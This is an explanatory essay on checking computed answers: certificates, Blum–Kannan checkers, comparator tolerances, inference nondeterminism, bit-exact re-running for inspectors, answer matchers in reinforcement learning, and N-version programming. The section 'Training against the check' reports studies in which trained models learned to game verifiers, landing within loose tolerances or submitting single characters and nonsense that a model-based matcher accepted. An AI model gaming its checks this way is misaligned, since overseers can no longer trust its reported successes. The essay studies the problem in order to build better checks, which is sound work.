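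Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that no rivals sit together. If a program finds a seating plan, the plan is its own certificate, since the host can check each pair of rivals. If the program reports that no plan exists, it has to show why. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn gives an odd cycle as the certificate for problems of this form, such as five guests in a ring, each a rival of the next. The guests would have to alternate between the tables around the ring, which would put the fifth guest with the first, who is also a rival.

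A claim that a plan is the best possible also rules out every better plan. Linear programming deals with such claims when the goal and limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. Suppose a workshop earns $40 on a chair and $50 on a desk. A chair takes one hour of cutting and two of assembly, while a desk takes two of cutting and one of assembly. The workshop has 40 hours for cutting and 50 for assembly. A language model outputs a plan for 20 chairs and 10 desks, with a profit of $1,300, and a claim that no plan earns more.

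The plan uses exactly 40 hours of cutting and 50 of assembly, so it is possible. To show that it is the best, the model supplies two weights, 20 for cutting and 10 for assembly. Write x for the number of chairs and y for the number of desks. Multiplying each limit by its weight gives

20·(x + 2y) ≤ 20 × 40 = 800

10·(2x + y) ≤ 10 × 50 = 500

and adding the two lines gives 40x + 50y ≤ 1,300. The left side is the profit, so no plan can earn more than $1,300.

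Every linear program that has a best solution also has weights that prove the solution is best, a result known as duality. The person checking the plan doesn't need to know this. Mehlhorn makes the same point about the related problem of pairing up as many connected points of a network as possible, where the user has to understand why the certificate proves the answer but not why such a certificate always exists.

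Requiring whole numbers can make the proof much harder. With 41 hours for cutting, the best weights limit the profit to $1,320, but the best whole-number plan, 19 chairs and 11 desks, earns $1,310, so the weights alone no longer prove that the plan is the best. A solver for such problems can instead log each step of its reasoning for a separate program to check. In a thesis on this method, Oertel developed a checker that works for several types of solver and formally proved it correct.

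Logs like these can also prove that a set of conditions is unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing meets all of them. Suppose a night shift needs Ana or Ben, Ben cannot work without Ana, Ana cannot work without Ben, and the two cannot work together. The first two rules imply that Ana works, and the last two imply that she doesn't. A proof of unsatisfiability consists of steps like these, ending in a contradiction, and the checker tests each step separately.

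A proof that the answer is "no" can be far longer than the certificate for a "yes". In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek studied whether one can color the whole numbers from 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers of one color satisfy a² + b² = c². This is possible for n = 7,824, and the certificate is a list of 7,824 colors. Their proof that it is impossible for n = 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes. A computer could still check the proof, but this took far more computation than checking the list of colors.

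All these certificates assume that the stated problem is complete, so the workshop's proof is useless if the problem omits that the workshop can sell only 15 chairs. They also assume that the checker has no bugs, which was not true of LEDA's one-page checker. Small checkers are at least short enough to prove correct, as Rizkallah does in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* for a program that checks shortest routes through a network.

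### Programs that check other programs

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a different approach in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker runs the program that gave the answer on further inputs and tests whether the outputs are consistent with each other, so the program doesn't have to supply a certificate.

One example is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program answers "the same", the checker can use it to work out which points correspond, then compare the connections. The answer "different" has no such obvious proof, so the checker tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the shuffled network is the same as the first. If the two networks are different, a correct program's reply always matches the coin toss. If they are the same,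 the program can't tell which one was shuffled, so its reply matches only half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong "different" goes undetected is about one in a million.

Under Blum and Kannan's definition, a program that is correct on all inputs must pass the check, and a program that is wrong on the input in question must fail it, each with a probability as close to 1 as the user wants. A program that is right on this input but wrong on others may pass or fail. The abstract of an early research grant, archived by Grantome, calls this a compromise between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

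The checker's work must also grow more slowly than the work of any program that solves the problem, so it cannot just solve the problem again. This makes it less likely to contain the same mistake. But the definition assumes that the program always gives the same reply to the same question. A language model may not, and one that remembers earlier questions could adjust its replies to fit them. The checker in the network example would still work, because remembering earlier questions would not reveal the coin toss, but other checkers might fail. Debate between models is another way of checking through questions.

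A certifying algorithm returns a proof with its answer, so the checker doesn't need to ask any questions. Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher made such algorithms a design principle of LEDA in 1995, and McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues surveyed the field in 2011. Mehlhorn requires that a valid certificate exist exactly when the answer is right, that there be an elementary reason why it proves the answer, and that it be trivial to test. Without the last two conditions, a program could submit a full record of its own calculation as the certificate, and checking it would mean redoing all the work.

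Mehlhorn also notes that randomized algorithms that are occasionally wrong have no certifying version. Freivalds' test is one of these. When it rejects a matrix, the vector r is a certificate of the error that anyone can check, but when it accepts one, it gives no proof that the matrix is correct and has a small probability of error.

### Which tasks have a cheap check

Few tasks people give language models are as precise as factoring. Many can still be checked with little effort, but the check may cover only part of what the user needs.

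| Task | Cheap check | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recompute the figure, or use Freivalds' test for a matrix product | Whether the inputs and the formula were right |
| Code with tests | Run the tests | Inputs that no test covers, and qualities such as security |
| Scheduling | Compare the schedule with each rule | Whether a better schedule exists, and rules nobody wrote down |
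| A claimed optimum | Test the weights or the solver's log | Whether the goal and limits describe the real problem |
| A claim that nothing exists | Check a proof of impossibility, if there is one | Whether the formal conditions match the question |
| A forecast | Compare it with the outcome, later | Whether to rely on it today |
| A summary | Look up each statement in the source | What the summary left out |
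| Advice | Verify the facts and figures it cites | Whether another course of action would have been better |

Code tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. Software can also pass its tests and still not be good enough to use.

Even the outcome of a single forecast gives little information about whether the forecast was right. If a model puts the chance of rain at 70% and it stays dry, the forecast may still have been right. It takes about 84 independent forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose "70%" events happen 70% of the time from one whose "70%" events happen 80% of the time. With that many, the difference is twice the standard error. A company deciding whether to build a factory has one forecast and cannot wait for the outcome.

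A reader can easily check a summary for false statements by looking up each sentence in the source. Omissions are much harder to find, because confirming that a two-page summary of a 300-page contract mentions every unusual clause requires someone to read the contract, which is the work the summary was meant to save. Advice is even harder to check, because the client follows one course of action and never sees how the others would have turned out.

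### The general claim that checking is easier than doing

Some AI safety researchers hope that people will be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves, because judging work takes less skill than producing it. Everyday experience offers some support for this, since people can see that a lamp lights up without knowing how to make one. *Automation and Validation*, a post on John D. Cook's website, makes a commercial argument for checking. It suggests that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its users could identify the other 10%.

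The claim fails as a general rule because checking an answer can be harder than producing it. The RSA numbers are an example. A computer can choose two large primes and multiply them in a fraction of a second. But for someone who receives only the product, no known method of confirming that it has exactly two prime factors is much easier than factoring it. The check becomes easy if the person who made the number reveals the primes, so whether a task is easy to check can depend on what the proposer provides with the answer.

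It can also be hard to check that an answer is complete. A set of linear limits, like the workshop's, defines a shape, and a program may have to list all its corners. Testing whether each listed point is a corner is easy. Confirming that none is missing can be harder, because mathematicians have shown that a fast way to do this for every such shape would also give a fast way to produce the list.

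Claims about every input cause similar trouble. A reduction is a program that turns each case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) points out that a checker has to confirm that the answers match for every input, which adds to the difficulty of deciding the two problems themselves.

Code can be harder to review than to write. A programmer can keep to techniques she understands, but a reviewer has to deal with whatever the author chose. A buyer without expertise can see that a new app runs, but may not know to ask whether it stores passwords safely.

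Some tasks have no written test of success. Choosing the best refrigerator for a family takes little computing, but nobody has defined "best" well enough for a program to check the choice. A written definition does not always solve the problem. Cook describes aircraft collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed, among other things, that both objects flew at exactly constant velocity and the same altitude, and real aircraft do not fly that way.

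Supporters of the claim reply that users can refuse answers that are hard to check. Suppose a user asks for a program that is certain to stop, and receives one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, but the user can reject this program and ask for one that obviously stops after ten steps.

This reply works when a checkable answer will do, as it will for many practical tasks. But it limits which answers the user can accept. A hospital that uses only staff schedules proven optimal will sometimes reject the best possible schedule, because the solver found it in a minute but could not finish the proof.

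## Comparing two results and acting on a mismatch

A language model gives a monthly payment of $954.37 on a $200,000 loan at 4% over 30 years, and a lender's code returns $954.83. The model used the right formula but rounded the monthly interest rate to 0.333%. Whether the two figures count as a match depends on the comparator, which can give the wrong result even when both calculations are sound.

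A comparator can reject right answers or accept wrong ones, and making it stricter or looser usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the proposer can keep trying after a rejection until something passes, wrong answers will sometimes get through even a good check.

### Choosing a tolerance

A rule that requires equality to the cent rejects $954.37, while a tolerance of $1 accepts it. But small differences are not always harmless. If the model had counted 359 payments instead of 360, it would have proposed $956.21, only $1.38 too high. If it had rounded the monthly rate further, to 0.33%, it would have proposed $950.22, $4.61 too low. No tolerance would let a lender accept this rounding but reject the miscount, because the miscount gives the closer figure.

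Suppose the lender checks 1,000 proposed payments, of which 900 are acceptable and 100 are wrong. Reviewing a flagged payment costs $10, and each wrong payment that gets through costs $200. The counts in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Tolerance | Acceptable payments flagged | Wrong payments missed | Cost of reviews | Cost of missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
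| 1 cent | 300 | 0 | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $1 | 100 | 5 | $1,950 | $1,000 | $2,950 |
| $5 | 0 | 20 | $800 | $4,000 | $4,800 |

The $1 tolerance is the cheapest here. If a missed error cost $20, the $5 tolerance would be cheapest, and if it cost $2,000, the 1-cent tolerance would be. Choosing a tolerance well therefore requires some idea of what each kind of mistake costs.

A tolerance can also be a percentage, which causes trouble when the numbers are large. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four programs that compare mathematical answers, one of which accepted any number within 0.01% of the right one. That program rejected every off-by-one answer when the right answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more, because 1 is exactly 0.01% of 10,000. It accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers overall, but that rate doesn't show the sudden change at 10,000.

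A tolerance based on a known source of harmless differences is safer. VeriFin allows a difference of half a unit in the last digit that a company reports, because rounding alone can produce a difference of that size.

### Correct programs on either side of a threshold

A tolerance on the final result doesn't help if a tiny difference earlier in the calculation changes a decision. Suppose a lender grants a $200,000 loan only if the applicant's debts are at most 60% of her assets. She has three debts, equal to 10%, 20% and 30% of her assets. Computers store most decimal fractions approximately, so the order of addition can affect the last digit. A program that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order gets 0.6000000000000001 and refuses the loan. Another program adds them in the reverse order, gets 0.6 and grants it. The outputs are $0 and $200,000, although neither program has a mistake in its logic.

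*The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) examines systems that run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. It shows that when the programs base decisions on comparisons of finite-precision numbers, it is impossible to guarantee consistent results.

Rounding the ratio to three decimals before testing it would fix this applicant's case, but an applicant whose ratio came out as 0.60049999 in one program and 0.60050001 in the other would still get two different decisions. Whole-number arithmetic works here, because 10 + 20 + 30 is exactly 60, but many calculations involve divisions or roots that have no exact decimal form.

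A more general remedy is for each program to report the ratio along with its decision. The comparator can then detect that the two ratios almost agree and send the borderline case to a person. Comparing only "grant" and "refuse" loses this information. Two wrong programs are also more likely to agree when there are only two possible outputs, which is why McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987), in *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, modeled agreement and correctness separately.

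### Why the same model gives different outputs

A language model makes a similar comparison each time it produces a token. It scores every possible next token and, at a temperature setting of 0, picks the one with the highest score. If the top two scores are nearly tied, a rounding difference can change which token it picks, and the model then generates the rest of the output from different text.

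*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains where the rounding differences come from. On a computer, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and the split can depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests it processes together. A user's answer can therefore change with how busy the server is.

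According to Thinking Machines, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order rarely cause mismatches when a model is only answering requests, though engineers often blame them. This is because the usual calculations add their parts in a fixed order for a given batch.

The company gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, so a comparator that required identical text would have wrongly reported an error.

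After the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this fix increased a job's running time from 26 seconds to 42.

### Re-running a model bit for bit

Someone who wants to confirm which model produced an output can avoid most of this cost by recording the conditions of the original run. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, shows how. It is meant for inspectors who need to check what an AI developer's chips have been running, for example under an international agreement. The inspector needs a record of:

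- the type of chip
- the exact model weights, in the format the developer used
- how the developer divided the work among chips
- the versions of all the software, including any custom code
- the batch size at each step

Most of these stay the same from one request to the next. The batch size changes, but recording it adds only one whole number per step. In some systems, the record must also include the lengths of the texts in the batch.

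With these conditions fixed, Cankaya ran the same inputs repeatedly on ordinary software and got results identical to the last bit, even on different chips of the same type. The number of other requests in a batch affected the result, but their contents never did. Repeated runs differed only for some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, where one piece of software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The same model gave repeatable results with different software.

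Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA chip, so an inspector would not need the same hardware. For one part of the small model Qwen3-4B, the program matched all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token sequence.

DiFR, which also replays a model's outputs, has to allow for small differences, whereas an exact re-run either matches or fails. Exact re-runs are slow on ordinary processors, but the inspector can re-run only a random sample of outputs. If a developer had misreported 0.1% of its records, re-running 3,200 of them would reveal at least one misreported record with a probability of 1 − 0.999^3200, or about 96%.

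The results cover running trained models on NVIDIA chips. Cankaya did not test training, which involves more operations whose order can vary. The program that imitates the chips doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, the design that most leading models use, although several of these models gave repeatable results on real chips. A match is strong evidence that the recorded model and setup produced the output, but not that the output is true.

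### Matching mathematical answers

When developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train a model on mathematics, the model attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with a stored one, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. The program has to recognize different ways of writing the same answer, such as 0.5 for 1/2 or 180 minutes for 3 hours.

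Matchers that follow fixed rules rarely accept a wrong answer but often reject right ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular matchers on four sets of problems. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were right, but they recognized only 86% of the right answers on average. The matchers did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more difficult to compare.

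Many of these rejections have trivial causes. Xin rewrote known answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a period at the end, so every rejection was a mistake. The four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of one matcher's failures. Two settings of the same software gave different verdicts on half of the rewrites, so a model's score on a mathematics test can depend on a setting that researchers seldom report.

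Xin also counted separately how often a matcher crashed or returned no verdict. The matcher that accepted 10,001 for 10,000 gave no verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites and accepted all the others. A test that used only right answers and ignored the crashes would have made it look like the most accurate of the four.

Language models can recognize unusual ways of writing an answer, but they tend to accept more wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, collected error rates that include these:

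| Matcher | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, on the test MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The last row comes from a different study that used artificially altered wrong answers, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others. It does show that some models err mainly by rejecting correct answers.

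Combining rule-based and model-based matching can help. Huang and colleagues applied fixed rules first and asked a small language model only about the answers the rules had rejected. The combination recognized about three percentage points more of the right answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were still right. A model trained with the combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, against 55.0% for one trained with only the rules, but training took about a quarter longer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found that a strong model-based matcher matters most when the answers are hard to compare.

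### What to do after a mismatch

If the comparator is working properly, a mismatch shows that at least one path is wrong, but not which one. Suppose again that a proposer is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and an independent check path is wrong on 5%. They disagree on 14% of questions, with only the proposer wrong on 9.5% and only the check path wrong on 4.5%. The proposer's answer is therefore right in about a third of the mismatches.

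The system can stop and withhold the answer. This suits payments, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake, but it also blocks those right answers. Sending mismatches to a person can recover those answers but requires 140 reviews for every 1,000 questions. The reviewer should see both results and their inputs, because the proposer's work alone would not reveal a mistake in the check.

A third result can settle many disagreements without a person. If a third path is also wrong on 5% of questions, independently of the other two, it settles the disagreement wrongly on 0.7% of all questions. The first two paths agree on a wrong answer on another 0.5%, so 1.2% are wrong in total. A reviewer who settled every disagreement correctly would still leave that 0.5%. A third path helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the others.

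The cheapest response is often to have the proposer try again, which weakens the check in a way that is easy to overlook.

### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose the check wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and the proposer is working on a problem it cannot solve. Each attempt fails the check with probability 0.99. If the attempts are independent, all 50 of them fail with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The chance that at least one bad answer gets through is therefore

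1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

or about 39%. To keep this chance at 1% over 50 attempts, the check could wrongly accept no more than about one bad answer in 5,000.

Usually the proposer has some chance of success. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this case. Let p be the probability that an attempt is right, t the probability that the check accepts a right answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt produces an accepted right answer with probability a = t·p, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = t·p + f·(1 − p). The probability of ending up with a right answer after as many as N attempts is

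(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, the chance that at least one attempt passes (the second factor) approaches 1, but the share of accepted answers that are right (the first factor) does not improve.

If the check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the proposer is right 90% of the time, 99.9% of accepted answers are right. If the proposer is right only 1% of the time, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Retries are therefore riskiest on hard problems, where people are most likely to allow many of them.

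Real attempts are seldom independent. If a proposer gives the same wrong answer 50 times to a fixed program, it gets the same verdict each time, so the chance that the answer is ever accepted stays at 1%. The overall risk is also below 39% if the check is weak on some problems and strong on others, because the wrong acceptances are then concentrated in fewer problems.

A limit on retries helps, since five attempts bring the chance to only 4.9%. The system should also record the number of attempts, so that a reviewer can be more suspicious of an answer that passed on the 50th try. After a failure, it should not tell the proposer the check's own figure, because the proposer could copy it and the resulting match would be worthless as evidence.

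### Training against the check

Random retries do not change the proposer, whereas training makes it produce more of whatever passed before. Suppose all of a proposer's answers are wrong and the check accepts 1% of them. With ten random retries, the chance that at least one wrong answer passes is only 9.6%. If each round of training instead doubles the odds of an accepted answer, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99 after ten rounds, so the check then accepts about 91% of the wrong answers.

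Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, observed this effect with a tolerance. They trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and rewarded any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50, the check was accepting nearly all wrong answers, because the models had learned to land within the tolerance. Almost every attempt earned a reward, so training did little to make their answers exact, and their accuracy stopped improving. The tolerances were 10% and 100%, far wider than a lender would use. When the check instead made mistakes at random, training mostly just took longer.

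The share of wrong answers that a check accepts before training poorly predicts how much it will harm a model's accuracy. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the check accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the models ended up less accurate. This is probably because the one-sided rule rewarded them for consistently guessing too high or too low.

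A matcher that is a language model has more weaknesses that training can exploit. Huang and colleagues trained a small model to be a better matcher, and it improved on a fixed set of answers. But when they used it to train another model, the rewards rose sharply after about 450 rounds while the share of right answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The model being trained had learned to submit single characters or long strings of nonsense, which the matcher accepted. A different matcher, which gave its verdict without writing out any reasoning, did not have this problem.

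Training does not always teach a model to exploit a check's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which programming tests accepted some wrong programs, but did not do so more often over 800 training steps. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a check is wrong than on whether the model can learn to trigger the check's mistakes. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

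A more reliable check can limit the damage. Egashira and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by using an exact check at one step in ten, though the models still learned to satisfy the tolerant check with wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers a check accepts. In their experiments, auditing some answers and adjusting the training based on the results reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The audits have to include answers that passed, because a team that looks only at mismatches will miss the errors its check accepts.

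## Several programs written to one specification

When two programs give different results, a third can settle the disagreement, as long as the programs rarely make the same mistake. Makers of aircraft and railway controls have used this idea for decades, though few could afford several teams to write the same program. Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software with little supervision, have made extra versions cheap.

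Programs written separately from one specification fail on the same inputs far more often than they would if their failures were independent, because many of the people or models writing the programs find the same inputs hard to handle. Voting among the programs mainly removes mistakes that only one of them makes, so it protects best against a single bad program.

### A majority of three

In 1977, the computer scientists Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, where N is the number of versions. Several teams receive the same specification, and each writes a program without consulting the others. The system runs every version on each input, and a comparator called the voter returns the output that most versions produced.

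Suppose a lender runs three separately written payment programs, each of which fails on a fraction p of inputs. The majority can be wrong if exactly two programs fail or if all three do. If the failures are independent, two particular programs fail while the other succeeds with probability p²(1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three fail with probability p³. The total is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

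If each program fails on one input in 1,000, the majority fails on only about three in a million. But at p = 1/2 the formula also gives 1/2, so voting doesn't help, and for larger p the majority does worse than a single program.

The formula is pessimistic for numerical outputs, since two wrong payments that differ leave no majority and let the voter stop.

Some systems run only two versions and do something safe when they disagree. Knight and Leveson (1986) describe two early examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that help the wings produce lift at low speed. If the outputs stay too far apart, the system disconnects, and the crew can still land using backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs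 gave different results.

### Two copies of the same program

A backup offers little protection against a design mistake it shares. On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement. The units, one active and one on standby, had identical hardware and software. The software tried to convert a value related to horizontal speed into a whole number, but the value was too large for the format. The code had no protection against this error, so the unit shut down. BTW Media reports that the standby unit failed first and the active one failed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.

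The designers had planned for random hardware failures, such as a broken part, which a second unit guards against well. Here both units were in working order, and the same software switched both off.

A separately written backup might have handled the conversion without failing, but its programmers would have worked from the same specification. That specification required the processor to stop after any software exception (an error that interrupts a program). It also left out Ariane 5's flight path, on which the value grew larger than it had on Ariane 4, the rocket the software came from.

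Identical copies of a program can still help if they run under different conditions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely linked machines. The pairs withstood 82% of software failures, because many of them depended on what else a machine was doing at the time. The two Ariane units lacked this protection because they were measuring the same flight at the same time.

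### The 1986 experiment

Before 1986, many engineers assumed that separately written programs would fail independently, but nobody had tested this rigorously. Knight and Leveson asked each of 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple missile defense system. The program read up to 100 radar points, tested 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. It had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and a single wrong one counted as a failure.

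Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million test cases.

The programs were good. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. To work out how often two or more should fail together by chance, Knight and Leveson multiplied the individual probabilities:

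P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p27)

Here p1 to p27 are the failure rates of the programs and P0 is the probability that none of them fails on a given input. The probability of a coincident failure is 1 minus P0 minus the probability that exactly one program fails. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) gives the expected number of coincident failures as 127 in a million inputs. Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, about ten times as many. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

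About half of the 45 faults found involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student's program checked for only one of these angles. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

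Knight and Leveson blamed these mistakes on gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug. The students' university did not explain the overlap either, since in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

The study covered one problem, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, but Knight and Leveson point out that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that the study tested one aspect of the method, whether failures are independent. The original paper says that the method may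 still work, but less well than the theory of independent failures predicts.

*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) uses the same data to report how much voting helped across every possible group of three programs. A single program failed on an average of about 700 inputs in a million, and the majority of three on about 37, which is 19 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed on about one input in a million, more than 600 times better than a single program. That estimate is calculated from the published failure counts and appears in neither paper.

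### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their programmers never communicate or influence each other. They considered all the programs that a population of programmers might write for one specification. The share of these programs that fail on input x, written θ(x), measures how difficult that input is.

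Now pick two of these programs at random. On a particular input x, both fail with probability θ(x)², because the two picks are independent. The chance of a joint failure on a random input is the average of θ(x)² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The variance of any quantity equals the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

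where E means the average over inputs. E[θ] is the chance that a single program fails, which makes E[θ]² the prediction under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common than independence predicts.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with a failure probability θ of 0.5, and the rest are easy, with θ = 0.001. A single program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599, or about 0.6%. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail with probability 0.00599², or about 0.000036. The actual probability is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025, about 70 times higher.

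When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one. In this example, that probability is 83%, so the other program fails 42% of the time when the first does. The error correlation r between the two programs is 0.41, although neither author knew anything about the other's work.

Hard inputs also change which arrangement of programs is best.

| Arrangement | Wrong if failures were independent | Wrong with hard inputs |
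|---|---|---|
| One program | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Three programs, majority wrong | 0.011% | 0.50% |
| Two programs, both wrong | 0.0036% | 0.25% |

Voting barely helps here, because three programs that each have an even chance of failing on a hard input also have an even chance of producing a wrong majority. A pair of programs that stops at any disagreement lets through at most half as many wrong answers, but it stops on 0.7% of inputs. Stopping suits a railway, where a red signal is safe, better than a system that must always act.

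Adding versions can even make majority voting less reliable. If 60% of the possible programs fail on a particular input, a single program chosen at random is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% and a majority of five 68%. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, the system was most reliable with seven versions and got worse with more. In another, a single program failed on two inputs in 10,000, and the target was fewer than one in a billion. Five versions would have been enough if they failed independently, but the system needed 17.

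The result applies to any checks that tend to fail on the same inputs, including several models answering one question or several proof checkers reading one proof. A company therefore cannot multiply two failure rates of one in 1,000 and claim one in a million. Littlewood and colleagues explain that it has to measure the reliability of the pair. To be 99% confident that a system fails on no more than one input in 1,000, a tester needs about 4,600 tests in a row without a failure. Showing a rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million tests. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need.

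### Methods that find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it to programs that use different methods, such as different algorithms, languages or ways of testing. Let θA(x) be the difficulty of an input for programs that use method A, and θB(x) the same for method B. Then

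P(both fail) = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance measures whether the same inputs are hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for method A alone and a different 1% are hard for method B alone. As before, each program fails with probability 0.5 on inputs that are hard for its method and 0.001 on the rest. Each program still fails on 0.6% of inputs, but the probability that both fail on the same input is 0.000011, less than a third of the 0.000036 expected if their failures were independent.

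In the loan calculation, an interest rate of zero is an input of this type. The standard payment formula then divides zero by zero, so a program that uses it without a special case fails. A program that simulates the loan month by month handles a zero rate correctly, but if it rounds every month, the errors may add up on very long loans, which the formula handles well.

Airbus deliberately varied how its teams worked on the A320's flight control software. But it is hard to know beforehand whether two methods have different weak points. Estimating θ for even one input would take many separately written programs, and a company that has its teams use two programming languages may find that they get the same geometry wrong in both.

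### The experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI in place of the students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. A configuration combined one of 23 models with the agent software that runs it, such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex, and one of three programming languages. Twelve configurations did not deliver what the task required, five programs crashed immediately, and four gave a wrong answer in the 200 acceptance tests, which left 48 programs.

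On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, including all those from Codex. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The excess was much larger within each language. Two or more of the 13 Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, when about three would be expected, and the count was also 419 for the Python programs and for the Rust programs.

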